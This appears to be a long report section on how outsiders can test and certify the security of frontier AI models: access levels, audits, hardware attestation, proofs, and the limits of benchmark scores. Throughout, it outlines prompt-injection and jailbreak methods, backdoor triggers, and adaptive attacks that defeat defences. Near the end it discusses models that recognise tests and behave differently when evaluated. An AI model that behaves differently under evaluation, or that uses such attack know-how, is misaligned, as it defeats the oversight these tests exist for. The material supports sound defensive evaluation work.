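Prompt injection is a partial exception. Anthropic's browser safeguards come only with its own products, so an outsider can test the model without them through the API and with them through the browser. Any filters that Anthropic runs on the API would still be on in both tests.

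Backdoors are much harder to detect with ordinary access. Suppose somebody has trained a model to leak files whenever it reads a certain three-word phrase. With 10,000 common words to choose from, there are a trillion such phrases, so a tester who tried a million of them would have a one-in-a-million chance of finding the right one. Tlaie and Farrell (2025), in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*, list ordinary attack testing among the methods that need only inputs and outputs, but for backdoors they recommend looking at gradients, which measure how strongly each part of the input affects the answer and require some access to the model's internals.

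Outsiders also can't tell whether somebody tampered with the training data, because a model's answers rarely reveal where it learned something. They can't tell whether a thief could copy the weights, either.

Repeated tests can catch a large unannounced change, but they can't prove that nothing has changed. If four of 200 email attacks succeed in September and 16 of 200 succeed in October, chance is an unlikely explanation and the provider has probably changed something. A rise from four to eight could easily be chance. FAR.AI found that the APIs sometimes blocked a request and let the same one through later, so results can vary even when the product stays the same.

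### How much access each line of the label needs

Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, sort the access that a provider can give outside testers into three levels:

- Access Level 1 (AL1) lets testers query the model before release, read its reasoning, switch its filters on and off, and use a version without refusal training. They also get basic information about the training and safeguards, and at least 20 business days.
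- Access Level 2 (AL2) adds the probabilities the model assigns to words, the filters' verdicts, and the ability to train the model further on the tester's own data.
- Access Level 3 (AL3) adds a full view of the model's internal states and gradients, a detailed breakdown of the training data, the provider's full internal test reports, and more than 20 business days.

Charnock and colleagues call AL1 "black-box" access, but it gives a tester far more than an API customer gets. The table therefore starts one step lower, with ordinary access. They designed the access levels for tests of dangerous capabilities, so matching the levels to the lines of a security label requires judgement.

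| Line on the label | Least access needed | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection on each surface, filters on | Ordinary | Results for the API may not apply to the provider's own apps |
| Jailbreaks and their cost, filters on | Ordinary | The provider's terms may forbid the test |
| System instructions or planted records leaked | Ordinary | The tester has to build a product with invented secrets |
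| Secure code, ordinary tasks, false refusals | Ordinary | The provider may have trained on public test questions |
| Any attack success rate with filters off | AL1 | The provider has to supply the switch |
| Any attack success rate without refusal training | AL1 | This version could help a criminal if it leaked |
| Which filter stopped an attack | AL2 | The answers would also help an attacker |
| Hidden backdoors | AL2 for some checks, AL3 for gradients | A clean result doesn't rule one out |
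| Private records leaked from training data | AL3 | The tester needs to know which records the provider used |
| Tampering with training data | AL3 | The provider may not know where all its data came from |
| Protection of the weights | An audit of the provider's systems | AL3 covers only the rules on employees' access |
| Data retention, repair times and incidents | The provider's records | Testing the model reveals none of them |

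Outsiders with ordinary access can measure every test result in the "filters on" column of the specimen label, which contains the figures the insurer needs most. They could start publishing that column now, but would need the provider's help to fill in the "filters off" column.

Outsiders cannot yet measure most of what is in the lower rows. Charnock and colleagues found no case in which outside testers had tried white-box methods on a closed model. Testers often had little time even for simpler tests, and those testing Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about a week. Charnock and colleagues nevertheless argue that providers could offer AL2 today, because contracts and controlled API access can deal with most of the security risk.

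### When a test breaks the provider's rules

An outsider who can run a test may still not be allowed to. Gleave warns in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* that trying to get harmful answers violates developers' usage policies. Legal protection for security researchers may not help, because companies often exclude jailbreaks from their channels for reporting security flaws. A provider can also close an account that breaks its rules. FAR.AI sent several hundred thousand prompts about weapons and hacking, which would look like serious misuse to anyone who didn't know their purpose.

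This gives providers some power over who grades them. Gleave runs FAR.AI, which tests models before release for many of the leading developers and has contacts at others, but he says companies still dispute how serious its findings are and don't promise to act on them. A university group with no such contacts has more to fear from a cancelled account. It might leave out the attacks most likely to get it banned, which would make every model on its scorecard look more secure than it is.

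CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research* describes one remedy, a set of promises to researchers written by HackerOne, which runs programmes that reward people for reporting security flaws. AI companies that sign up agree not to sue researchers over authorised work, and to support them if somebody else sues them. The scheme is voluntary and doesn't protect research that the company hasn't authorised.

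OpenAI and Anthropic have kept tighter control over outside testing. OpenAI chooses the members of its network of outside testers and commissions their work, which for some comes to only five to ten hours a year. Anthropic asks researchers to do only as much testing as they need to prove that a flaw exists, and to coordinate with the company on when they publish. The limit on testing is sensible for an ordinary software flaw, but measuring an attack success rate requires hundreds of attempts after the first success.

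Prompt injection should be easier for outsiders to test than jailbreaks, because the test can use a harmless goal. The insurer could build a trial assistant, give it records of invented claimants, and count how often a hidden instruction gets it to add a certain word to its replies. This would give the insurer a figure for the attack surface it cares about.

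## How can a provider's results be checked without releasing the model?

Without releasing the weights, a provider can let outside auditors test the model in confidence, or it can run the test in a way that produces a certificate anyone can check. Audits are more practical for large closed models today, because the certificates still require a lot of computing time and the trials so far have used small models.

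Both methods are most useful for the label's "filters off" column and for figures from the provider's own tests.

### Auditors with confidential access

In an audit, the provider shows outsiders confidential information and they publish their conclusions without it, as accountants do with a company's books. Under the proposal in *Frontier AI Auditing*, an audit of a security label might run as follows:

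1. The auditor and the provider sign an agreement on what the auditor may see, keep and publish.
2. The provider gives the auditor access to several versions of the model, with a switch for the filters.
3. The auditor runs its own private attacks and repeats a sample of the provider's tests.
4. The provider can correct factual errors, but it has no say over the conclusions.
5. The auditor publishes a summary and gives the full report to the provider's board.

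The most sensitive material can stay in the building, where auditors read it on site or on laptops that the provider monitors.

The proposal defines four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which indicate how much confidence an audit deserves. They differ from Charnock and colleagues' access levels, which describe only what a tester can see.

| Level | Length | What auditors see | Estimated cost | What they could still miss |
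|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Weeks to a few months | Several versions of the model through an API, filters on and off; a few internal documents | $300,000–$600,000 | Any deliberate concealment; gaps between documents and practice |
| AAL-2 | Months | The model with all its safeguards removed; samples of logs; staff in several departments | $1 million or more | Sophisticated fraud; problems in systems they didn't sample |
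| AAL-3 | Several years | The weights, the training data and anything else they ask for | Several million dollars a year | Collusion, or deception that compromises the monitoring itself |
| AAL-4 | Continuous | All of that, plus surprise inspections and tamper-evident logs | Several million dollars a year | Entirely new ways of cheating |

The costs are loose estimates. In January 2026 only AAL-1 was feasible. The proposal's forecast was AAL-2 by mid-2026 and the two higher levels in 2027 at the earliest, if large investments began soon.

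AAL-1 is enough to fill in the label's "filters off" column. But auditors at that level accept much of what the company says without checking it, and they might not notice if the version they tested differs from the one on sale. At AAL-2, auditors check for that difference. They also reproduce some of the provider's internal tests, which could expose a provider that had published only its best results. The label should show the level next to the tester's name, since "independently audited" could mean either.

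The buyer also has to trust the auditor, who may depend on the audited company for income. To reduce this conflict of interest, the proposal would require auditors to disclose their financial ties and impose a waiting period on staff who move between auditor and provider. Standard contract terms would make it harder for a provider to shop around for a lenient auditor. From AAL-3 upwards, someone other than the provider would have to pay for the audit. If a provider refused access without a good reason, the auditors would count that against it.

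In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to "embedded" outside evaluators in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, and Sam Altman said OpenAI would match the commitment. Because they would stay longer, these evaluators could notice changes that a three-week test would miss. The insurer will benefit only if they are allowed to publish what they find, including results that make the company look bad.

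### What an audit report should disclose

Two auditors can both report that they found no successful attacks, although one had two weeks and an ordinary account while the other had three months and a filter switch. Staufer, Reuel and colleagues (2025), in *Audit Cards*, list six things a report should cover so that readers can tell such audits apart:

- who the auditors are and what expertise they have
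- what they tested, and what change would make the result obsolete
- how they tested it
- what access, time and money they had
- who chose them and who paid them
- whether anybody reviewed the work, and how to report an error

Auditors should also justify their choices, state their assumptions and admit the limits of their findings.

Staufer and colleagues then scored 20 reports on leading models from 2023 to 2025, some by developers and some by outside groups. Each item earned 2 points for full disclosure, 1 for minimal disclosure and 0 for none. Reports averaged 1.25 for what they tested and 1.15 for how they tested it, but only 0.35 for access and resources and 0.15 for selection and payment. Thirteen reports disclosed nothing about access, and 17 disclosed nothing about who chose or paid the testers. The scores measure only disclosure, so a low score doesn't mean the tests were bad.

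The specimen label already lists who ran the test and who paid for it. It should also state what access the tester had and what would make the result expire. For the insurer's assistant, the expiry entry could read "valid until the provider changes the model, its filters or the tools it can use".

### When both sides have secrets

Evaluators also have information to protect, especially their test questions, because a provider that sees the questions can train its model on them. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025) argue in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* that most arrangements for outside testing protect the provider but neglect this risk.

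They define the problem with four sets of information. P(M) is what the model's owner wants to keep private, and R(E) is what the evaluator requires from the owner. If the two overlap, there is a privacy problem. P(E) is what the evaluator wants to keep private, and R(M) is what the owner requires from the evaluator. If these overlap as well, the problem is mutual. Suppose an auditor needs a version of the model without safeguards, which the provider doesn't want to release. The provider asks to see every successful attack so that it can check the auditor's grading, but the auditor wants to keep the attacks private so that it can use them again next year.

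The two simplest ways to check a provider's results are to give the auditor the model's weights, which the auditor could leak, or to have the auditor send its attacks through the provider's API, where the provider can record them. Because of this second risk, Bucknall and colleagues note, OpenAI's o3 was tested only on the "semi-private" version of ARC-AGI, a reasoning test, and not on the version that its designers keep fully hidden.

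In a third arrangement, the provider loads the model onto a neutral computer, the auditor loads the test, and only the agreed result leaves the machine. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends environments like this, in which the provider can't watch or influence the test. Both sides have to trust whoever operates the machine, and the provider has to run its most valuable asset on a computer it doesn't control. OpenMined's trial with Anthropic and the UK institute used a secure enclave to reduce the need for trust, but the model it tested was from 2019.

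An easier but partial remedy is for the auditor to publish a hash of its attack file before the test. When it retires those attacks a year later, it publishes the file, and anyone can check that it matches the hash. A match would show that the auditor didn't swap in harder or easier attacks after seeing the results. The provider could still record the attacks as they came in.

### Hardware that signs the result

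Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, turned the enclave into a complete procedure for certifying test results. In outline:

1. The auditor and a regulator agree on the test's code and questions.
2. An enclave starts up from software that anyone can inspect. The hardware signs a fingerprint of that software with a secret key that nobody can extract.
3. The provider and the auditor check the signature and the fingerprint. If both are right, the provider sends the weights and the auditor sends the test, each encrypted so that only the enclave can read them.
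4. The enclave runs the test and releases a single overall score.
5. The enclave issues a signed certificate, or attestation, that ties the score to the hash of the model and the hash of the test. The certificate goes into a public log.

A buyer can look up the certificate and confirm that this model got this score on this test, without seeing the model or the test.

The prototype ran on Amazon's cloud with a compressed copy of Llama 3.1, an open model with 8 billion weights. Schnabl and colleagues sent it 500 prompts from each of three public benchmarks. Running the model in the enclave cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens, compared with $2.61 on an ordinary processor without an enclave and $0.12 on a graphics chip (GPU), the usual hardware for AI. The paper's introduction says the enclave costs 21.7 times as much as the GPU, but that is the ratio for the ordinary processor. At these prices, the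 enclave costs about 48 times as much as the GPU.

A label with 200 targets and 100 attempts at each needs 20,000 replies. At 300 tokens per reply, generating them would cost about $350 in the enclave and $7 on the GPU. Providers can afford $350, but the time might be an obstacle. At the prototype's speed of 1.84 tokens per second, one enclave would take 38 days, while the GPU would take about eight hours. A commercial model would probably be many times larger than the one in the prototype.

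Most of the delay comes from running without a GPU. Newer GPUs have a protected mode, and Schnabl and colleagues think a production version could bring the overhead down to about five times. When they wrote, that mode worked on only one GPU at a time, so a model that needed several could not run in it.

The model was compressed to fit within the memory limit. The compressed copy scored 51.4% on a test of general knowledge, compared with 58.9% for the uncompressed model on the GPU. It produced toxic replies in 2.4% of cases, compared with 2.6%. The two runs also differed in how much text the model could handle at once. The procedure can certify that a compressed copy came from a particular model, but not that the two resist attacks equally well, so providers should state on the label when it is based on a compressed copy.

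Everyone involved has to trust the company that makes the secure hardware. In the prototype this was Amazon, which also sells access to Claude, so a sceptical buyer might want the result confirmed on another maker's hardware. Running the same test on several makers' hardware would let each party choose which maker's certificate to trust. But it would also put the weights and the test inside more machines, and a flaw in any of them could leak both. Researchers have found such flaws before.

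The certificate covers only what was inside the enclave. If the provider's filters run on other machines, the certified figure belongs in the "filters off" column, regardless of how the provider advertises it. An automated attacker could run inside the enclave as part of the test, although the prototype used fixed prompts. Human attackers, such as those who devised Anthropic's browser test, would have to work from outside.

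### Proofs that need no special hardware

A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Here the statement would be that the provider's model scored 3% on a certain test, and the secret would be the weights. It would work like this:

1. The provider publishes a commitment to the weights. Like a hash, it doesn't reveal them, but it prevents the provider from substituting others later.
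2. The auditor fixes the test.
3. The provider runs the test. Software translates every addition and multiplication along the way into a huge set of equations, which hold only if the provider used the committed weights and made no mistake.
4. The software condenses the equations into a short proof, which anyone can check much faster than they could repeat the test.

A short proof can be convincing because a check at one random point is very likely to catch an error. Suppose the correct calculation corresponds to one straight line on a graph and a provider's incorrect version to another. Two different straight lines cross at most once, so if a checker compares them at one of a billion positions chosen at random, the chance that they match is at most one in a billion. Real proofs use more complicated curves and many more positions. They also mix in random numbers, so the checker learns nothing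 about the weights from the value at the checked position.

The buyer now has to trust only the mathematics and the software that writes the equations, not a hardware company. The drawback is that this takes a lot of computation. South and colleagues built such a system in 2024. Schnabl and colleagues, who have a competing method, describe it as orders of magnitude slower.

If producing a proof took 1,000 times as long as producing a reply, proving the results of an 11-hour test would take about 15 months on the same machine. The proof would also have to cover the model that grades the replies. A provider might do better to start with something smaller, such as a filter that scans incoming email for hidden instructions. It could prove how many attacks the filter catches without revealing how the filter works.

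### How a valid certificate can mislead

A certificate shows only that a calculation was carried out as described, whether it relies on hardware or a mathematical proof. If the test consists of 50 well-known jailbreaks that every provider blocks, the provider can truthfully certify an attack success rate of zero. If the grader misses a quarter of successful attacks, the certificate will still be valid, but the total it reports will be too low. An enclave runs whatever the two sides load into it, without the objections an auditor could raise to a weak test.

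A model can answer the same prompt differently each time, so the provider could also run the test repeatedly and publish only the best result. Suppose the true attack success rate is 5% and the test has 200 attacks. A single run would produce about ten successes. A provider that ran it 20 times would have a 72% chance of at least one run with five or fewer, and could certify a rate of 2.5% or lower. The rules could prevent this by requiring the provider to register each run in the public log before it starts, so that readers would notice a missing result.

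### Is the model on sale the one that passed?

A provider also has a motive to show auditors one model and sell another. A model that refuses a lot will do well in a security test, but customers may prefer one that refuses less. Bucknall and colleagues suggest giving every version an arbitrary ID, which would identify it without revealing how it works. This would help an honest provider and its auditors track which version was tested, but it wouldn't stop a dishonest provider from attaching that ID to a different model.

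Honest providers can cause the same problem through what *Frontier AI Auditing* calls configuration drift. The certified model's weights stay the same, but the provider relaxes a filter, connects a new tool, changes the system instructions or sends some requests to a cheaper model at busy times. The attack success rate could then rise even though the hash of the weights still matches the certificate.

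Schnabl and colleagues would solve the problem by keeping the model in an enclave after the test. The enclave would load a model only if its hash matched the certificate, and each reply to a customer would include proof that the tested model had produced it. This is the strongest guarantee available, but the provider would bear the extra cost of the enclave for every customer as well as for the test.

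Without an enclave, auditors can statistically compare the audited model with the one customers use. *Frontier AI Auditing* includes "statistical model signatures" among its methods for AAL-2. In a simple version, the auditor would ask the audited model 1,000 times to name a whole number from 1 to 10, then do the same through an ordinary customer account that the provider can't recognise as the auditor's. If "seven" comes up 420 times from the audited model and 330 times through the customer account, chance would produce such a large gap less than once in 10,000 trials, so the models or their settings almost certainly differ. A real signature would combine many such questions.

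The method is worse at detecting partial substitution. If the provider sent only a tenth of customers' requests to the other model, the expected gap would shrink from 9 percentage points to 0.9. The auditor would need about 100 times as many questions to detect it with the same confidence.

A harmless change to the system instructions could also alter how often the model picks seven, so a difference doesn't show that anything is wrong. Nor do matching results prove that the models are identical, because a little extra training could weaken the model's resistance to hidden instructions without changing how often it picks each number. Auditors should therefore also repeat some of the label's own attacks on the customer's account, since a change in those results is what the insurer would care about.

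### What is safe to publish?

Even when a result is reliable, publishing it might help attackers. The simplest precaution is to publish the scores but keep the test questions and working attacks private.

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal programmes for Congress, took a similar approach. According to MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing*, GAO investigators covertly tested Claude, Gemini, Grok and ChatGPT in spring 2026. They got past each platform's safeguards in less than 12 hours and obtained information that could help with a bombing or an attack on the electrical grid. GAO's report, released on 18 November, gives these findings but withholds the prompts and methods.

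GAO also left the platforms unnamed in its detailed findings, so a buyer can't tell which platform gave what help. It had good reason to do so, because it assigned two platforms to each scenario and ran too few trials for statistical significance. It agreed with Anthropic that the results didn't support comparisons. A label's publisher would need many more trials to responsibly name the platforms alongside their results.

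Publishing scores for named products wouldn't save jailbreakers much effort, because they can discover which models are weak without a label. FAR.AI needed an average of only $58 to find a universal jailbreak for Grok 4.5. The objection that scores would direct attackers to the weakest product is still plausible for jailbreaks, since somebody who wants forbidden help can choose any model.

The objection is less convincing for prompt injection. A thief who wants the insurer's files has to attack the assistant that the insurer uses, so a rival product's bad score doesn't help. If the thief knows which model the assistant runs on, a high success rate for attacks by email might be encouraging, but the thief could also test the assistant directly by sending it 20 emails. The insurer has no similarly easy way to compare five products before it buys one. Publishing the scores therefore seems likely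 to help buyers more than attackers.

Publishing more detailed results is riskier. An attacker who read that 60% of attacks hidden in calendar invitations succeed would know where to begin. A reasonable compromise would be to publish the success rate for each surface immediately. The breakdown by technique, which Conley and Chang want with every release, could follow after the provider has had perhaps 90 days to fix the worst weaknesses.

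### The White House's unpublished framework

The White House has been much more secretive about its framework for testing advanced models, which President Trump ordered in June 2026. Companies can volunteer to give the government access to new models for up to 30 days before release, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. Officials finished the framework by the 1 August deadline and briefed companies soon afterwards, but didn't publish it.

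Protect Democracy, a non-profit, requested the framework's text under the Freedom of Information Act and sued four agencies on 1 September. Allen (2026) explains the request and the lawsuit on the organisation's behalf in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*. The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, when CBS News reported on it again. Later that month, Protect Democracy narrowed its request to four kinds of record, including the framework and its legal basis.

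The government replied on 30 October, refusing to release any of the 30 records (60 pages) that officials had found. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) describes the reply, and The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* also reported the refusal. The index sent with the reply lists a seven-page document called "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", dated 31 July, and 28 messages to AI companies about "trusted partners" that could use a model before its release. The government cited national security, confidential business information and the privacy of presidential advice, among other grounds. As of early November, Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on whether these grounds were valid.

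The public therefore knows the framework's title, date and length, but not what it requires, which companies take part or which models it covers. The insurer can't find out whether the model it is considering went through the tests, so the framework doesn't help it choose.

Some of this secrecy may be justified. The tests concern how well models can hack, and Semafor argued in an opinion column that a government would want to keep what it learns about such abilities private anyway. According to TechRadar's *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework to hide corruption*, the White House says security tests may contain classified information. A spokesperson added that the administration won't "broadcast" even unclassified material to everyone.

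These reasons justify hiding the test tasks and perhaps the detailed results, but they are weaker grounds for hiding the rules. Semafor acknowledged that nobody approves medicines by secret methods or tests car safety in secret. Secrecy can also make it harder for companies to join. Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* pointed out that a company left out of the briefing might have to decide whether to volunteer without knowing what it was volunteering for.

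The government's testing centre, recently renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), has also stopped publishing its research, according to Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House*. In August, members of Congress asked why its reports on particular AI systems had suddenly stopped. CAISSI still issues general advice. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* describes ten recommendations CAISSI helped write for handling AI agents that escape their operators' control.

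CAISSI has also worked on a test with public results and private questions. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* reports that Scale AI and the centre wrote 600 chemistry questions with both peaceful and harmful uses, and that Scale tested about 30 models on them. Scale announced that the models answered about half correctly, with the best at around 67%. The White House could likewise publish the number of models tested, the method and a summary score while keeping every hacking task secret.

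## Does a good score mean the model will resist a real attack?

A good score shows that a model resisted the attacks in one test. It is weaker evidence that the model will resist an attacker who adapts to it, and it becomes less informative as the product and the attacks change. Testers can correct for most of these weaknesses, but some of the corrections make scores harder to compare.

### Fixed lists and attackers who adapt

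In a fixed test, every model faces the same list of attacks. A real attacker who fails can look at the reply and try something else. A defence that blocks the attacks on the list may therefore still fail against somebody who designs an attack with that defence in mind.

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections. The designers of most of them had measured attack success rates near zero. Attackers who could adapt to each defence succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12. The attackers had generous budgets and many of the defences were research projects, so 90% isn't an estimate for any commercial product. But the result makes a near-zero rate on a fixed list of attacks much less reassuring.

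Later results are consistent with this. *INFUSE* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) cites a public competition from 2026 in which people used hidden instructions to attack 13 models, including some leading models with their defences in place. Attacks succeeded against all 13, more than 8,000 times in total.

Fixed tests can also leave out the kinds of attack that adaptive attackers prefer. In *SoK*, Damianakis and Psounis (2026) collected attacks from 20 public datasets and sorted a sample of them by the method used to influence the model. Common benchmarks covered only some of these methods. Entrants in LLMail-Inject, a public contest to attack an email assistant, favoured methods that those benchmarks underrepresent. An insurer whose assistant reads email should therefore want at least one score from a test in which the attacker adapts.

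### One attack can decide the ranking

*aiXamine* (Deniz, Boshmaf and colleagues, 2026) tested more than 120 models and gave each a jailbreak score, the average of three tests. Jailbroken uses known techniques, such as role play. Cipher encodes harmful requests. PAIR uses a second language model to keep rewriting the request in response to the target's replies, so it is the only one of the three that adapts.

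The table gives the percentage of attacks that five of the models resisted. The names in brackets are the versions Deniz and colleagues tested, which they list in an appendix.

| Model | PAIR | Jailbroken | Cipher | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 99.00 | 99.72 | 99.65 | 99.46 |
| Claude-4.5 (Haiku 4.5) | 96.00 | 99.52 | 99.88 | 98.46 |
| GPT-5 (GPT-5 mini) | 75.00 | 98.82 | 96.80 | 90.21 |
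| Claude-3.5 (3.5 Haiku) | 41.00 | 99.07 | 71.55 | 70.54 |
| Gemini 3 (3 Flash preview) | 20.00 | 94.90 | 96.15 | 70.35 |

Qwen, Claude-4.5, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 mostly keep their ranking when the score is broken down by test. Their order is the same on PAIR and Jailbroken, and only Qwen and Claude-4.5 swap places on Cipher. But the size of the gaps depends heavily on the test. Gemini 3 is 28 points behind Claude-4.5 on average, and PAIR accounts for about 90% of that. A buyer who saw only the two fixed tests, Jailbroken and Cipher, would think the models were nearly equal.

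Claude-3.5 and Gemini 3 have almost the same average but different weaknesses. Claude-3.5 resisted twice as many PAIR attacks as Gemini 3 but did much worse on coded requests. Across all the models, the gap between the kinds of jailbreak a model resisted best and worst averaged 47 points, the widest gap for any of the nine properties that Deniz and colleagues measured.

Qwen's first place means little. Nearly all the PAIR scores are whole numbers, which suggests the test used about 100 targets. With that many, a model that resists the attack on 96 targets has a 95% interval of roughly 90 to 98, and one that resists it on 99 has an interval of roughly 95 to nearly 100. PAIR also dates from 2023, so developers have had years to train against it. Even a score of 99% on PAIR is limited evidence that a model would resist a skilled attacker who studies it.

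The short names in the table could also mislead a buyer. Someone who rejected Gemini 3 Pro because "Gemini 3" scored 70.35 would be relying on a test of a smaller, cheaper model.

Caution may explain part of the ranking. Deniz and colleagues also measured how often models answer harmless requests that look risky, and the same four models rank in exactly the reverse order: Gemini 3 scored 94.4, GPT-5 87.9, Claude-4.5 82.3 and Qwen 79.6. On one set of such requests, Qwen answered only 43%. The relationship across all the models is weaker (a correlation of −0.39), so a good jailbreak score doesn't always come with refusals of harmless requests. The reversal among these four is still a reason to print the two scores side by side.

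### A low rate from runs that ended early

Nguyen and colleagues built INFUSE to test prompt injection in agents that work through a computer's command line. Each agent gets one of 40 ordinary tasks, such as fixing a bug, and one of 56 instructions is hidden in a file or another place the agent may read. Of the 19 models they tested, Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the lowest injection rate, 3.2%.

They warn against reading this as robustness. Each run had a spending limit of $1 to $3, depending on the task, which cut Sonnet's runs short. An agent that stops early may never reach the hidden instruction, or may not have time to act on it. It also looks odd that, without any attack, Sonnet completed 62.5% of the tasks while Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller and cheaper model, completed 75%.

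The 3.2% comes from a language model that judged each run by reading its record. Programs also checked the computer for traces of the attack, such as altered passwords or uploaded files, and found them in 11.4% of Sonnet's runs. Six of the other 18 models did better on this second measure. The programs sometimes flag an ordinary action as an attack, so 11.4% may be too high.

A tester can easily fix this problem by reporting how many runs hit a limit and counting only the runs in which the model encountered the injection, as Anthropic did in its browser test. The insurer could also have seen that something was wrong from the label's line for ordinary tasks completed.

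However, an agent that completes its tasks isn't necessarily safe. GPT-5 finished the user's task in 94.3% of the attacked runs, yet it followed the hidden instruction in 26.3% of them. It often carried out the instruction as one more step in the job. An employee who tried the agent for a week might therefore see only good work.

Results also depend on the harness, the software that connects a model to its tools. INFUSE uses a simple harness in which the agent types commands. It also repeated 456 combinations of task and attack, all of which had led to a successful attack in the simple harness, with the same models in two commercial harnesses, Claude Code and Codex CLI. Only 102 of the attacks (22%) succeeded again.

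This doesn't mean the commercial products are 78% safer, because the researchers didn't retry attacks that had failed in the simple harness, and some of those might have worked in the others. The models' ranking could also change. In the simple harness, GPT-4o-mini followed 46.5% of this group of attacks and Haiku 4.5 followed 9.5%. When the researchers repeated the successful attacks in Claude Code, 19% worked again on GPT-4o-mini and 28% on Haiku, although Haiku's figure rests on only 25 cases. The insurer's assistant has its own harness, so the insurer should repeat a small test on the finished product before relying on a published rate.

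### Graders that disagree

Nguyen and colleagues had three language models from different companies grade the same 2,996 runs, and their verdicts differed on 9.1% of them. When the main grader, GPT-4o-mini, graded 388 runs a second time, it gave the same verdict on 90.2% of them.

The researchers then asked people to label 219 runs without seeing the machine verdicts. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, on which 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. People scored 0.85 with one another, and the majority verdict of the three models scored 0.92 with the people's consensus. GPT-4o-mini alone scored 0.53 and missed 24 of the 60 runs in which people thought the agent had obeyed the attacker. The sample deliberately included many disputed runs, so the error rate over the whole test is probably lower.

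The choice of grader affected the models' rates more than their order. The three graders' rankings correlated at 0.92 or higher. But a grader with a different definition of success can reverse a comparison. When GPT-4o-mini graded the runs, the small Llama-3.2-3B was marked as following hidden instructions in 29.9% of them and GPT-5.4 in 12.6%. With programs that looked for concrete traces, the rates were 16.2% for Llama and 19.6% for GPT-5.4.

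One likely reason is that the language model grader counts an agent that starts to obey but fails, while the programs count only finished results. A weak model may often try to obey but seldom succeed. For a label, I would use a panel of graders to measure the main rate and report completed harm separately.

### Training on the test, and publishing the best try

As with FAR.AI's pass mark, a provider can train its model on the attacks in a test, and the score will then overstate how well the model resists other attacks. Deniz and colleagues released their datasets and scoring programs so that others can repeat the work, but any developer can also train on them.

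Testers can check whether a model has learned the published attacks by also trying secret ones of the same kinds and difficulty. If 1% of the published attacks succeed but 9% of the secret ones do, the gap suggests that it has. Testers have to change the secret attacks from time to time, because the provider can record them during a test.

Providers can also test several versions and publish only the best result. In *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), Singh, Nan and colleagues found that some companies had done this on Chatbot Arena, which ranks models by people's votes between pairs of anonymous answers. Meta tested 27 private versions before releasing Llama 4.

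When a provider submits several versions of a model and publishes the best score, some of the benefit is luck, as it is when a provider repeats one test and publishes the best run. Testing the chosen version once more on new attacks would correct for this. The organisers could also publish how many versions each provider submitted. aiXamine's rules allow the same problem, since providers can submit models privately and later hide a public result. Nothing suggests that a provider has used this to improve its ranking.

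### Models that recognise a test

A model might also behave differently if it detects that it is being tested. Test emails often contain clues, such as invented company names or a web address with "attacker" in it. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham et al., 2025) reported that leading models could tell tests from real conversations better than chance, but not as well as people.

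Suppose the insurer's assistant recognises 60% of test emails as tests and ignores every hidden instruction in them, but follows 10% of the instructions in emails that seem real. The measured attack success rate will be 4%, while a convincing email from a thief will succeed 10% of the time. A test could also overstate the risk, because a model that treats nothing in a test as real might follow an instruction it would otherwise refuse.

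Testers can make this less likely by copying the style of real correspondence and running the test inside a working assistant with plausible records. They can also run the same attacks in an obviously artificial setting and compare how often they succeed. A large difference would be a warning, but a small one wouldn't prove that the model had taken the realistic test for real use, because it might have recognised both as tests.

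### How soon a score expires

A score can go out of date when the provider changes the model. Deniz and colleagues therefore recorded the date of each test on a closed model. Those tests took place in November and December 2025, and the paper came out in August 2026. Anthropic retired Claude 3 Haiku before the INFUSE researchers had finished with it.

Extra training can undo a model's resistance to some attacks. Deniz and colleagues compared Llama 3.1-8B with a version trained further on answers from DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model. They gave both models simple language questions reworded to mislead them. The original scored 56.9 out of 100 and the retrained version scored 2.6. Another training method improved the same score for a different model, so nobody can assume whether an update will raise or lower resistance.

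Changes to the safeguards matter as much. For five models, Nguyen and colleagues selected tasks on which attacks often succeeded, then added instructions telling the agent to obey only its user. The average injection rate fell from 58.2% to 14.3%. Rewriting incoming text to remove commands helped less on average and made two of the five models slightly worse. If the insurer shortens its assistant's instructions to save money, it could lose protection that the published score depended on.

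New attacks can make a score obsolete even if the product stays the same. Damianakis and Psounis cite Google's measurement of a 32% rise in malicious injections on the web between November 2025 and February 2026. More attempts give attackers more chances to find out what works, though the rise doesn't prove that the attacks became more effective.

A label should therefore expire after a fixed time, perhaps six months, as well as when the provider changes the product. A full test after every small change would be expensive, so the provider could first repeat perhaps 200 of the attacks and order a full test only if their success rate had risen by more than chance would explain. A new method of attack should also trigger a retest, even if the provider hasn't changed the product.

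### What NIST's proof shows about fixed defences

*Robust AI Security and Alignment* (Vassilev, 2025) proves that no fixed set of guardrails can withstand every adaptive attack. The paper appeared in *IEEE Security & Privacy* in May 2026, and NIST, where Vassilev is a researcher, announced the result in June (NIST, 2026).

Vassilev adapts a theorem that Kurt Gödel published in 1931. Gödel showed that any consistent set of rules for proving facts about whole numbers leaves some true statement unproved, if the rules are powerful enough and a machine could check the proofs. Adding that statement as a new rule produces a larger set that leaves another true statement unproved. In Vassilev's version, guardrails replace the rules, and a prompt that gets past the guardrails replaces the unproved statement.

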